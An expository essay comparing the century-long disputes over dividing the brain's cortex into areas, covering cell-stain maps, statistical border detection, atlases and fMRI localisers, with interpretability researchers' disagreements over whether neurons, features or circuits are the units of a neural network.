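# Dividing Brains and Neural Networks into Units: What Neuroscience's Disputes Teach Interpretability

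## What is being divided, in the brain and in a neural network?

Parcellation is the division of all or part of the brain into separate regions by a stated rule. Neuroscientists have parcellated the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, for more than a century, and their maps often disagree. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what an artificial neural network does from its internal workings, face a similar problem. Before analysing a network, they have to decide whether to look at single computing units, larger components, patterns spread over many units, or groups of parts that carry out a task together.

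The strip of cortex that controls movement, for example, can be divided differently by its cells and by its activity. It lies just in front of the central sulcus, a deep groove that runs down each side of the brain. Anatomists draw its exact borders by how its cells look under a microscope, as the review *Betz cells of the primary motor cortex* explains, and by that method it is usually one area, area 4. In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, and found six regions in each hemisphere's strip. Three control the foot, the hand and the mouth. The other three lie between and below them and are active during many different movements. Some anatomists also use cell differences to split area 4 lengthwise into a front part (4a) and a back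 part (4p), but these parts don't match the six regions either. *The role of the left primary motor cortex in apraxia*, a study of stroke patients, reports that only the middle one of the three in-between regions overlaps with 4p, and that none overlaps much with 4a.

### The cortex and the four criteria for an area

*Parcellating Cerebral Cortex* (Van Essen and Glasser, 2018) reports that the human cortex is on average 2.6 mm thick and covers about 920 cm² in each hemisphere. A mouse's cortex covers less than 1 cm² per hemisphere. Most of the cortex has six layers, and the same types of cell occur throughout, but the size and density of the cells and their distribution over the layers vary from place to place.

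Eickhoff, Constable and Yeo compare the cortex with other organs in *Topographic organization of the cerebral cortex and brain cartography*. Every piece of a liver does the same work, so removing some of it reduces the organ's capacity without abolishing any one function. A kidney has visibly different compartments for different functions. The cortex has a single building plan, like the liver, but damage to a small part of it can take away language and leave vision intact. So different parts of the cortex do different work, but the tissue is not obviously divided into separate pieces.

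A cortical area is a patch that differs from its neighbours, and neuroscientists look for four kinds of difference. The primary visual cortex, V1, has all of them. In the macaque monkey they look like this:

- Cell structure: one of V1's layers contains a dense band of myelin, the fatty insulation of nerve fibres, and V1's border is razor sharp under several different stains.
- Function: many of its neurons respond only to edges at a certain angle, or to movement in a certain direction.
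- Connections: it receives its main input from a relay station deep in the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus, and has links with 25 other cortical areas.
- An orderly internal map: neighbouring points in V1 respond to neighbouring points in the opposite half of the visual field.

To count a patch as an area, Van Essen and Glasser require a reliable difference in at least one of the four. Eickhoff and colleagues describe a stricter classical view, on which structure, function and connections should all change at the same border. That view would exclude some widely accepted areas, such as several of the mouse's higher visual areas, which have distinct maps and connections but which nobody can yet fully outline by cell structure. Under the looser standard, almost any reliable difference could justify a new area, so someone has to judge whether it marks an area or only a subdivision inside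 one.

Neuroscientists developed the criteria mostly in the sensory cortex of animals, where there is a retina or skin surface to map. The prefrontal cortex has no such surface to map, and Eickhoff and colleagues say that researchers give the map criterion less weight there. Van Essen and Glasser think this goes too far, and report orderly patterns inside the areas of the language network. Function is also hard to define in these regions. Psychologists have used many terms, including "self-control", "salience detection" and "effort investment", for whatever process keeps people at a demanding task, and it is doubtful that such terms can distinguish two neighbouring patches.

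Each criterion also covers several related measurements. When anatomists stain early visual cortex for the receptors of different neurotransmitters, the borders they see agree well with those on the cell maps, but any one border usually shows up for only some of the receptors.

The criteria conflict when applied to the movement strip. The strip contains one complete map of the body, which counts in favour of a single area. But the hand and foot parts of such a map are bound to differ in activity and connections, and those differences look like borders to anyone who goes by function. Van Essen and Glasser keep the strip whole, on the grounds that all its parts have similar local wiring and carry out similar computations. Eickhoff and colleagues suggest that the hand and face parts may be separate "neurobiological atoms", meaning modules that each perform one operation. Both groups know about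 the differences within the strip but disagree over which ones should count as borders.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer treats text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced what is now the standard picture of this process. At each position in the text there is a running vector, the residual stream, and every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer at some position, the vector that leaves is

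*x*′ = *x* + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the artificial neurons),

where the neurons work on the stream after the heads have added to it. After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it scores that position and the earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those positions in those proportions. In "Anna thanked Tom because he", a head might move information about Tom to the position of "he".

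Artificial neurons work within a single position. Each one computes

*a* = *f*(*w* · *x* + *b*),

which means that it multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights *w*, adds them up with a constant *b*, and puts the total through a simple function *f* (one common choice turns negative totals into zero). The result *a* is a single number. It determines how much of a fixed vector, the neuron's own, goes back into the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often dissect because it is so small, has 12 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons in each, and a stream 768 numbers wide.

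Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the network computes its activations (the values of *a*, *x* and so on) anew for every text. The weights roughly correspond to a brain's wiring and the activations to its activity, so researchers face the same choice about which of the two to divide.

In one respect, a neural network is much easier to divide than a brain. Nobody disputes where an attention head or an artificial neuron begins and ends, because the program specifies it, and researchers can record every activation and remove any part. In the brain, even whether a single cell is one unit is open to doubt. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) points out that the branches of some cortical neurons behave as independent units, each with its own nonlinear response, and that the number of such compartments depends on which aspect of their function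 one considers.

People do dispute whether the parts in the program are also the parts of the computation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states that an analysis built on wrong assumptions about a network's basic units is doomed. If a network stores information in combinations of neurons, someone who examines the neurons one at a time will not find it.

Early interpretability researchers mostly studied neurons one at a time, an idea they took partly from neuroscience. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the neuron doctrine of Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Charles Sherrington, which holds that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Convenience must have helped too, since a neuron's activation can be read directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability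 Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely the later histories of the two fields matched. Neuroscientists found cells that responded to faces, thought these cells explained how the brain represents objects, and then shifted their attention to information that many cells carry jointly. Researchers on image-recognition networks found units that responded to particular objects, and then learned that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Single neurons in both systems often respond to several unrelated things. For artificial networks, a leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

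### "Feature" and "circuit"

Once researchers had begun to doubt the neuron they needed another word for the basic unit, and most of them settled on "feature". They did not settle on a meaning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that within mechanistic interpretability it can refer to any of these:

- a single artificial neuron
- a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations that rises and falls with some property of the text
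- an entry in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns (a second network, trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active entries at a time)
- a node in a circuit

In causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, the corresponding object is a hidden factor that helped generate the data, so it need not be inside the network. Joshi and colleagues themselves call any subspace of a representation a feature, and treat whether it means anything as a question for experiments.

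These definitions disagree about what counts as a feature. Suppose a dictionary entry is active on text about coffee, but switching it off changes nothing in the network's output. The entry is a feature under *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which uses the term for any unit in the autoencoder's dictionary layer. It probably also qualifies under *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which requires a direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept. It does not qualify under *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which requires a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore correctly report very different numbers of features in the same layer.

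Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe another ambiguity. People use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The two need not match one to one, because a network may represent one concept in several ways. The clearest usage keeps "feature" for a property that a network is thought to represent, usually as a direction, and "latent" for an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A latent is then a candidate feature, and further evidence is needed to determine whether it is one.

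A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. A well-known example is a group of attention heads that works out who is receiving something in a sentence about giving. Some researchers build circuits out of heads and others out of latents, so a dispute over features is also a dispute over circuits. Joshi and colleagues add that the usual evidence for a circuit doesn't fully support the claims made about it. If removing a circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts researchers tried, that shows the circuit matters for those prompts, but not that it is the only set of parts that would have passed the test.

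### Three jobs for a unit

Part of the trouble is that people want different things from a unit. The least demanding use is to name a location. Scientists use "Brodmann area 9", named after the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, to report roughly where in the brain a finding lies, just as they use "head 9 in layer 9" for a transformer. A label used this way has to be stable and widely shared, but it can be quite bad in other ways. Eickhoff and colleagues complain that the field's standard reference is still a guess at the three-dimensional locations of areas that Brodmann drew schematically in 1909, and that some of these areas group many different functions under one number.

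Units also compress data. A brain scan contains roughly 200,000 to 400,000 small cubes of grey matter. Comparing the activity of every pair takes about 45 billion comparisons with 300,000 cubes, but only about 65,000 with 360 regions. A division made for compression is good if it loses little of the information the researcher needs, and it may work better without sharp borders. Sparse autoencoders usually have more latents than the layer has neurons, but they still compress the data because only a few latents are active at once.

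The most demanding job for a unit is to play a part in an explanation. Williams and colleagues adopt the philosophers' account of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A part belongs in the explanation if it contributes to the phenomenon, which researchers can test by intervening on that part. Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe the zebra finch, which stops singing properly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region, but recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream.

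A unit can do one of these jobs well and another badly. The hand region of the movement strip and the hand region of the neighbouring touch area tend to be active together, so it makes sense to merge them for compression. Van Essen and Glasser object that a parcel joining them, however useful for reducing data, is not a cortical area, because one region carries commands for movement and the other carries touch. The classical area was attractive because it promised to do all three jobs. If each area were uniform inside and different from its neighbours in every respect, a single map would serve for naming, compression and explanation.

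Either system may have one correct division of that kind, several, or none. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which suggests that it has natural divisions to find. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition and would judge each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Hu and colleagues would treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to be tested again for each phenomenon. Percival Bailey and Gerhardt von Bonin published a map in 1951 that showed almost the whole human cortex as largely uniform, which would leave very little to divide.

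If there is one correct division, rival maps contain errors, and better data should make them agree. If there are several, some disagreements will remain even with perfect data, because each rule for dividing reflects something real. If there are none, the borders will shift with the researcher's settings, and no independent evidence will favour one set of borders over another. Interpretability researchers have nearly perfect data, since they can read every weight and activation, yet they still disagree about the units. That is some reason to doubt that better scanners and microscopes alone would settle how to divide the brain.

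## Why did maps of cell structure never settle how many areas the cortex has?

Most classical maps of the cortex are based on cytoarchitecture, which is the size, type, density and layering of its cells. In the first quarter of the twentieth century, anatomists who divided the human cortex this way counted anywhere from 17 areas to more than 100. They largely agreed about a few conspicuous areas, such as V1 and the strip that controls movement, but disagreed about the much larger part of the cortex in between.

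### How an anatomist draws a border

To see the layers, an anatomist hardens a brain, cuts it into blocks, slices the blocks thinly and stains the slices. Triarhou, in *Pre-Brodmann pioneers of cortical cytoarchitectonics II*, describes how Alfred Walter Campbell, an Australian pathologist at an asylum near Liverpool, did this between 1900 and 1903. He cut his blocks at right angles to the main grooves, so that each slice showed the folds in cross-section. He made the slices 15 or 25 thousandths of a millimetre thick and stained them alternately for cell bodies and for myelin.

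The anatomist then follows the ribbon of cortex along a slice, looking for a change in the pattern. Brodmann (1909), in *Regional variations in cell structure of the cerebral cortex*, lists what can vary: the number and make-up of the layers, the density and size of the cells, and the thickness of the whole cortex and of each layer. In front of the central sulcus, for example, layer IV, a band of small granule cells, is almost missing, and layer V contains Betz cells, which are giant pyramid-shaped neurons. Behind the sulcus, granule cells are plentiful and Betz cells are rare or absent. The anatomist marks the change, finds it again on the next slices, and copies the line onto a drawing of the brain's surface. That last step loses a lot of information because about two thirds of the cortex lies inside the grooves, according to the retrospective *Brain Structure and Function*.

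This procedure doesn't specify how many properties have to change, or how abruptly. Grafton Elliot Smith, an anatomist in Cairo, concluded that areas never merge gradually and that one can determine every border exactly. The Swedish physician Carl Hammarberg reported a gradual transition even at the edge of V1, where other anatomists see one of the clearest borders in the brain. Triarhou suspects that Hammarberg's specimens from that region were poor.

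### Seventeen areas, 43 or 180

The main classical maps compare as follows.

| Map | What the anatomists looked at | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 1905 | Slices stained for cells and for myelin | 17 |
| Elliot Smith, 1907 | Unstained slices, through a magnifying lens | More than 30, plus limbic areas |
| Brodmann, 1909 | Slices stained for cells | 43 |
| Von Economo and Koskinas, 1925 | Slices stained for cells | 107, by the usual count |
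| The Vogts and their collaborators, 1900–1970 | Slices stained for myelin | 180, in a modern reconstruction |

Wrong totals circulate for several of these maps. Brodmann's numbers run up to 52, but *A Protocol for Cortical Type Analysis of the Human Neocortex* points out that his human map has no areas 12 to 16 or 48 to 51, which leaves 43. (He used some of the missing numbers for other animals, such as 13 in marmosets and lemurs.) *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics* credits him with 52 areas. It also gives Campbell 14 and Elliot Smith 50, whereas Triarhou gives Campbell 17 and Elliot Smith more than 30.

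Oskar and Cécile Vogt, in whose laboratory Brodmann worked, wanted to divide the cortex into its basic structural units, and used myelin stains as well as cell stains. Their school published its myelin results lobe by lobe, from different brains. Rudolf Nieuwenhuys and colleagues later transferred the data to a single standard brain and arrived at 180 areas. *A map of the human neocortex showing the estimated overall myelin content* lists 64 frontal, 30 parietal, 6 insular, 17 occipital and 63 temporal areas. This total is provisional. In *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, Nieuwenhuys and Glasser (2024) withdrew part of the frontal map because some areas near the movement strip were much too wide, and they now think that area 40 is part of area 38.

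Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas labelled areas with letters, one for the lobe and others for the position and microscopic details. Their total depends on whether one counts variants and intermediate zones as separate areas. The large frontal area FD, for example, has seven variants.

These maps rested on very few brains. Bailey and von Bonin (1951), in *The Isocortex of Man*, reviewed their predecessors' material and found that Campbell had fully examined three human hemispheres. Von Economo and Koskinas seem to have had three brains, and took most of their photographs from one hemisphere. Brodmann never said exactly what material he had used. He published a detailed account of the areas in a monkey's brain, but only brief descriptions of six areas in the human brain. Physiologists and surgeons nevertheless treated his map as established.

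### "The whim of the individual student"

In *The cytoarchitecture of the cerebral cortex of ateles* (1946), Lashley and Clark used a study of the spider monkey to criticise the whole field of cortical mapping. They wrote that charts of the cortex are "little more than the whim of the individual student" unless anatomists state their criteria clearly and others can verify them. Bailey and von Bonin opened their chapter on the brain map with this sentence, then tried to find their predecessors' borders for themselves.

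They worked mainly from one very well preserved brain, from a healthy young man who died in an accident. To test their own judgement, they photographed many parts of the cortex where all six layers are clearly developed, pasted the photographs onto cards and shuffled them. They could always describe some difference between two cards, but it was rarely greater than the difference between two places on the same fold. They decided to trust a distinction only if they could learn to recognise it without knowing where a picture came from.

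Bailey and von Bonin could not confirm many well-known borders. They looked for von Economo's area FDΔ, which lies roughly where Brodmann put area 46, and found at most a very small spot that somewhat resembled it. Area 9, which surgeons were then removing from psychiatric patients, seemed to them little more than a name for a location, and two other anatomists had also failed to find it. They could not distinguish von Economo's area PD, on the back wall of the fold behind the central sulcus, from its surroundings. They thought he had seen only the cortex's normal change in thickness between the top of a fold and its wall. They also gave up area 4s, a band of large cells in front of the movement area, although von Bonin had described it only two years earlier.

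Bailey and von Bonin suspected that anatomists were partly seeing what earlier maps had led them to expect, and wondered whether Brodmann's map had subconsciously influenced von Economo's area PD. The written descriptions were not much help either. Von Economo described the upper parietal region as a single area with regional differences in thickness and cell size, and Bailey and von Bonin complained that he never explained how a single area with such differences could be told apart from several areas.

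Variation between people made the areas harder to map. The front edge of the movement area should run along the foremost Betz cells, but isolated ones turn up well ahead of the others. Anatomists can therefore draw the edge only for the slice under the microscope, and published maps suggest that its position differs from brain to brain. On the underside of the frontal lobe, the folds vary so much that Bailey and von Bonin thought it illegitimate to copy a map from one brain onto another.

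They accepted that the cortex varies, including at the border between Brodmann's areas 17 (V1) and 18 and between frontal cortex with and without a granular layer. Their own map has about nine colours, blended where one type passes into the next. They objected to drawing the faint difference between areas 18 and 19 with the same firm line as the obvious one between 17 and 18.

Bailey and von Bonin criticised others for using too few brains, but relied mostly on one themselves. If area 46 varies between people, its absence from that brain doesn't show that it is absent from others. The card test shows only that two experts could not reliably tell two pieces of cortex apart by eye, so the pieces may still differ. Bailey and von Bonin partly conceded this. They allowed that one could draw finer distinctions, but denied that these served any useful purpose "at least at present", since nobody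 knew what the differences meant for function.

### Measuring the border

Judging borders by eye was unreliable, and the obvious remedy was to measure the tissue. Adolf Hopf, of the Vogt school, had already used photometry to measure myelin by how much light a stained slice lets through. But according to *Myeloarchitectonic maps of the human cerebral cortex*, he used it only to describe areas he had already marked out. Karl Zilles, Axel Schleicher, Katrin Amunts and their colleagues in Germany developed a method for finding the borders as well, and published the standard version in 1999.

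A computer divides the image of a stained slice into tiny squares and records what percentage of each square is cell body. It then reads these values along lines that cross the cortex from the outer surface to the white matter, the fibre-filled tissue underneath. Because the cortex is curved, the lines have to bend with it. Fischl and Sereno (2018), in *Microstructural parcellation of the human brain*, describe the usual method of treating the inner and outer surfaces as two electrically charged plates and following the field lines between them. Each line yields a profile, a curve of cell density against depth, with peaks at dense layers and dips at sparse ones.

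Ten numbers summarise each profile. Five describe the curve itself: its average height, the depth at which its centre of gravity lies, and its spread, skewness and peakedness. The other five are the same quantities for the curve's slope, with minus signs ignored. The computer then takes two neighbouring blocks of profiles, averages the ten numbers within each block to get **m**₁ and **m**₂, and calculates how far apart the blocks are:

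*D*² = (**m**₁ − **m**₂)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**m**₁ − **m**₂)

Here **S** measures how much the ten numbers vary, individually and together, among profiles within a block. If each profile had only one number, *D* would be the difference between the two blocks' averages divided by the typical spread within a block. *D*, called the Mahalanobis distance, is large when the difference between the blocks is large compared with the variation inside them.

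The pair of blocks slides along the cortex one profile at a time, giving a value of *D*² at every position. If a border lies exactly between the blocks, *D*² should reach a peak there. To test whether a peak could be chance, the researchers convert it into a statistic called Hotelling's *T*²,

*T*² = [*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)] × *D*²,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of profiles in the two blocks. They correct for having tested many positions, and repeat the analysis with different block sizes, typically from about 10 to 24 profiles. A peak counts as a border only if it stays in the same place across several block sizes and turns up again in neighbouring slices.

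This answers Lashley and Clark's complaint fairly directly, because the criteria are explicit and another laboratory with the same slices and settings should get the same line. It also improves on the card test, since the computer can detect a small but consistent difference that a person would miss.

Folding remains a problem. Schleicher and colleagues accepted slices that were less than 60 degrees from perpendicular to the cortex. Fischl and Sereno found that 46% of a real human cortex meets this condition in slices parallel to the face, and about 53% in each of the other two standard directions. The rest has to be cut in a different direction, which usually means using a different brain. Fischl and Sereno expect folding to add significant noise in almost every region. A measured border can therefore still be partly an effect of a fold, as Bailey and von Bonin believed of area PD.

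### The Julich-Brain atlas

The German group has used the method to build Julich-Brain, an atlas based on ten brains from body donors. *Cytoarchitecture, intersubject variability, and 3D mapping of four new areas* (2022) describes the steps after border detection. The researchers mark each area on scans of the slices, rebuild it in three dimensions, and warp all ten brains to fit a common template. They can then count how many of the ten brains have a given area at each point in the template, so the atlas records the variation that had undermined the older maps.

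For users who want one map with no overlaps, the researchers assign each point to its most probable area. If four brains have area A at some point, three have B and three have C, the map shows A. The map's clean borders therefore come partly from a voting rule, and they don't show how much the brains vary.

In 2019 the atlas had 100 areas and covered about 70% of the brain, according to *Human visual cortex is organized along two genetically opposed hierarchical gradients*. By 2024 it covered about 80% of the cortical surface, Nieuwenhuys and Glasser report. Users need to cite the release because the contents change between releases. *Characterization of the angular gyrus in an older adult population* relies on version 2.6, and the atlas has since reached at least version 3.1. In 2026, *Organization, fine structure, and stereotaxic maps of the human Bed nucleus* added a small structure below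 the cortex.

The number of areas has mostly gone up. *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas* (2025) covers a region just in front of the movement area. Campbell and Brodmann had each treated this region as roughly one area. *Pioneers of modern brain research* (2025) puts the likely total for the whole cortex at about 200, close to what the Vogts had believed. The Vogts may have been right that the finer differences exist, even though they had no reliable way to show it.

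### What a statistical test cannot decide

The test detects differences between neighbouring blocks, but blocks can differ without a sharp border between them. Suppose cell density rises steadily over two centimetres of cortex. Any two neighbouring blocks will have different averages, and with enough profiles the difference will be significant. Requiring a peak in *D*² gives some protection, because a perfectly even slope produces none. But if the slope is a little steeper in the middle, *D*² will peak there, and the method will mark a border in the middle of a gradual transition. Brodmann reported such transition zones. *A tutorial and tool for exploring feature similarity gradients with MRI data* (Bajada, Costa Campos and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring how sharp each border is with the Vogt–Bailey index, named after the two sides of the old dispute.

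The number of areas also depends on the stain. Using a cell stain, Brodmann identified a single area 19 in the visual cortex, while a member of the Vogt school, using a myelin stain, divided the same territory into 17 areas. Fischl and Sereno point out that Paul Flechsig's 1920 myelin map correctly identified several heavily myelinated visual regions, none of which Brodmann had identified correctly. As with the receptor stains, a border that is clear in one stain can be invisible in another. Measuring cell density more carefully won't reveal a difference in the fibres, and no statistical test can determine whether cells or fibres should define an area.

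The test result also depends on how many profiles each block contains. When both blocks contain *n* profiles, the formula above reduces to *T*² = *nD*²/2, so the same difference between two pieces of cortex gives 5*D*² with blocks of 10 profiles and 12*D*² with blocks of 24. With finer sampling or better images, researchers can detect smaller differences, and some of these will be as faint as the ones Bailey and von Bonin dismissed. A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but someone still has to judge whether it marks a new area.

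The Julich researchers also measure how different their areas are. *Cytoarchitectonic parcellation and functional characterization of four new areas* covers a region on the underside of the brain and arranges the four areas in a tree according to how much their cell structure differs. Two of them, Ph2 and CoS1, were especially alike. Someone who wanted fewer areas could merge those two first, and the tree alone would not show that this was wrong. The researchers support their division by comparing it with brain scans, which suggest that the four areas have different roles in navigation and memory formation. The cell measurements could not have provided this evidence about function.

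### The mouse prefrontal atlases

Standard atlases still disagree on how to divide the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in the mouse, the animal whose brain laboratories now study most. They are most consistent on the inner surface, less so on the outer side, and least on the orbital areas on the underside. The atlas by Franklin and Paxinos has four orbital areas (medial, ventral, lateral and dorsolateral), while the one by Hof and colleagues has three. These differences remain even though two of the difficulties with the human brain should matter much less in mice. The mouse's cortex is smooth, so folds can't distort its layers, and animals of one inbred strain are nearly identical genetically.

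Anatomists still divide the cortex using criteria much like those of a century ago. For example, they separate the prelimbic area from the infralimbic area below it by how distinct layers II, III and V look. The layers are distinct in the prelimbic area and mostly merge in the infralimbic area. But layer II sometimes remains visible in the infralimbic area too, so anatomists have to decide how much merging is enough to call an area infralimbic.

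*What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?* (Laubach, Amarante and colleagues, 2018) compared the leading rodent atlases and found inconsistencies between them and even within single atlases. It also surveyed established prefrontal researchers about the terms they used and found little consensus. The problem extends beyond the prefrontal cortex. *Enhanced and unified anatomical labeling for a common mouse brain atlas* placed the two most widely used sets of labels, from Franklin and Paxinos and from the Allen Institute, in the same three-dimensional space. The borders often differed even where the regions were similar, and one Allen region corresponded to three in the Franklin and Paxinos set.

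These differences affect how people read experiments. Two laboratories that silence cells at the same coordinates but use different atlases may report results for two different areas. A reader may then think the results conflict, or miss that one study repeats the other. Laubach and colleagues propose relying more on the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, because everyone can see it. They also propose replacing some rodent names with those that primate researchers use for the anterior cingulate cortex. These changes would make reports easier to compare, but they would not determine how many areas there are.

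## What do experiments on brain activity pick out as a unit?

Anatomists could not determine from cell stains and statistics which differences in the tissue matter for what the brain does. Researchers can instead start from activity. They pick something people do, such as looking at faces, and search for the part of the cortex that responds to it most. They usually use a functional localiser, an experiment that finds a region by comparing activity under two conditions.

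### Finding the face area

The best-known localiser finds the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to other things. *No Evidence for Automatic Remapping of Stimulus Features or Location* contains a typical recipe. A volunteer lies in an fMRI scanner and looks at 20 blocks of pictures, some of faces and some of houses, with 24 pictures to a block and half a second for each. The scanner measures the signal separately in each voxel, or small cube of tissue. For each voxel a computer then works out, in essence,

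*t* = (response to faces − response to houses) / (standard error of that difference).

The top line is the contrast. A large *t* means that the voxel responded more to faces, by a margin that noise would rarely produce. Researchers set a threshold for *t*, making it stricter the more voxels they test, and keep the voxels above it. Several separate clusters usually remain, so they need anatomy to tell them apart. The face area is the cluster on the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the brain's underside, and a cluster on another fold further back is the occipital face area. In the main experiment, researchers usually average the signal over a region's voxels and treat the average as the region's response.

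Which regions count as face-selective depends on what faces are compared with. Some laboratories use houses, while *Multivoxel Patterns in Fusiform Face Area Differentiate Faces by Sex and Race* used a mixture of bodies, scenes, objects and scrambled objects. *Properties of face localizer activations and their application* found that this choice has a strong effect. With landscapes as the comparison, for example, the occipital face area came out too large and included neighbouring cortex that responds to objects in general. A region can even count as face-selective when faces don't raise its activity above the resting level. In the upper part of one region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, activity fell below the resting level for both faces and the comparison pictures, but fell less for faces.

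Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that such contrasts assume the two conditions differ only in the process of interest, and that adding this process leaves all the others unchanged. If faces hold people's attention better than houses do, the contrast will also reflect that difference in attention.

The threshold matters just as much, and researchers often adjust it. *Face Processing in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, set it at *p* < 0.001 but relaxed it to *p* < 0.01 for three participants so that a face area would show up in them too. *The implicit processing of categorical and dimensional strategies* tuned the threshold separately for each person and region until the region contained between five and ten voxels. When researchers tune the threshold this way, they choose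 the region's size rather than discover it.

The position of the strongest response is much more reliable than the edge of the responding region. *Properties of face localizer activations* rates the reproducibility of the peak in the right face area as excellent. It also compares the face area with maps of cell structure and concludes that only parts of the cytoarchitectonic area FG-2 are face-selective, so the localiser and the cell maps give different units here.

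### The 2006 argument over localisers

By 2006 some reviewers had begun to insist that brain-imaging studies include a localiser. Karl Friston, Richard Henson and three colleagues objected in *A critique of functional localisers* (2006). Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher defended the method in *Divide and conquer* (2006), and Friston and Henson replied in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* (2006).

Saxe and colleagues argued that the same coordinates can fall in different functional regions in two people, so averaging a group blurs neighbouring regions together. They showed that the face area looks more selective when researchers locate it in each person than when they take it from a group average. Friston and Henson accepted that brains differ but denied that this calls for a localiser, a separate scan used to find the region, since researchers can analyse each brain individually without one. They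 also warned that a localiser can hide real differences. If some people use one region for a task and others use another, researchers who identify regions by function alone will treat the two as the same region.

The next premise concerned statistical power. Testing tens of thousands of voxels requires a much heavier correction for chance findings than testing a handful of regions. Friston and Henson called the claimed advantage "nonsense", because power depends on how much of the brain one searches, and anyone can restrict a whole-brain analysis to a small volume. They were right about the statistics, and Saxe and colleagues had already acknowledged that a region chosen by anatomy, or by coordinates from earlier studies, brings the same benefit. But Saxe and colleagues had some evidence that researchers were not making the corrections. Of 1,705 articles in one database that reported a *p*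 value for a brain location, 49% reported only uncorrected values.

The two sides argued hardest over whether the localiser should be a separate experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the face area responds more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. With a localiser, the researcher finds the area by comparing responses to faces and objects in one scan, then compares responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces in a second. Friston and colleagues preferred a factorial design, a single experiment that includes familiar and unfamiliar faces and familiar and unfamiliar objects. The researcher finds the voxels that respond more to faces than to objects and tests whether familiarity affects their response. Unlike the localiser design, which doesn't vary the familiarity of the objects, this design can also show whether familiarity matters more for faces than for objects.

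Saxe and colleagues objected to using the same data twice. If noise happens to make a voxel look face-selective, the researcher will select that voxel and then measure the same noise as part of its response. Friston and Henson replied that this affects only the contrast used for the selection. For two independent measurements *A* and *B*,

Cov(*A* + *B*, *A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) − Var(*B*),

which is zero if the two are equally noisy. Selecting voxels by a sum therefore does not bias a test of the difference. In a balanced factorial design, the face effect and the familiarity effect are related in the same way, so selecting by one doesn't favour the other.

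That is enough for testing familiarity, but sometimes the researcher also needs an unbiased estimate of the effect used to select the region. Saxe and colleagues gave the example of the parahippocampal place area, which Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher had found because it responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. To learn whether the furniture or the layout mattered, Epstein and Kanwisher ran a second experiment with furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture alone. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones. If they had taken the response to furnished rooms from the data that defined the region, it would have been too high, which would have biased the comparison. Saxe and colleagues were right about this, though a combined analysis wastes less data when the researcher needs no such estimate, as Friston and Henson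 correctly argued.

On averaging, Friston and Henson had the better argument. An average represents a region well only if the whole region responds alike. If half of it becomes more active and half less, the average may show no change. Saxe and colleagues answered that researchers should test for uniformity, and often do. One study found that patterns of activity within the face area distinguished faces from other things but not bottles from shoes. That is good evidence about the face area, but the researchers got it by looking at activity within the region rather than by averaging over it.

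Friston and Henson also objected that measuring a single region can't show that a response is specific to that region. They thought the fame of the fusiform face area had led people to neglect other face-selective regions. Saxe and colleagues recommended using several localisers together. In their example, three neighbouring regions respond to photographs of bodies, but only the right extrastriate body area responded more to body parts seen from someone else's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people missed this small effect, but a second laboratory in another country replicated it with the same localiser.

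A localiser assumes that a region keeps its preference when the task changes. Saxe and colleagues did not fully answer the worry that this preference depends on context. They cited evidence that such regions stay in the same place from one scanning session to the next, but this does not rule out a change in preference between a memory task and a naming task.

They conceded that the sharp borders in published images come from the threshold, but argued that a thing can be real without a precise edge, and compared the face area to Mount Fuji. The comparison works for an isolated peak but helps less in the region near the temporal and parietal lobes. *Properties of face localizer activations* found several peaks of similar height there, so researchers have to decide how many areas to count.

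Friston and Henson expected localisers to disappear as scanners and pattern analysis improved. Researchers still use them twenty years later, which suggests that the practical advantages were real.

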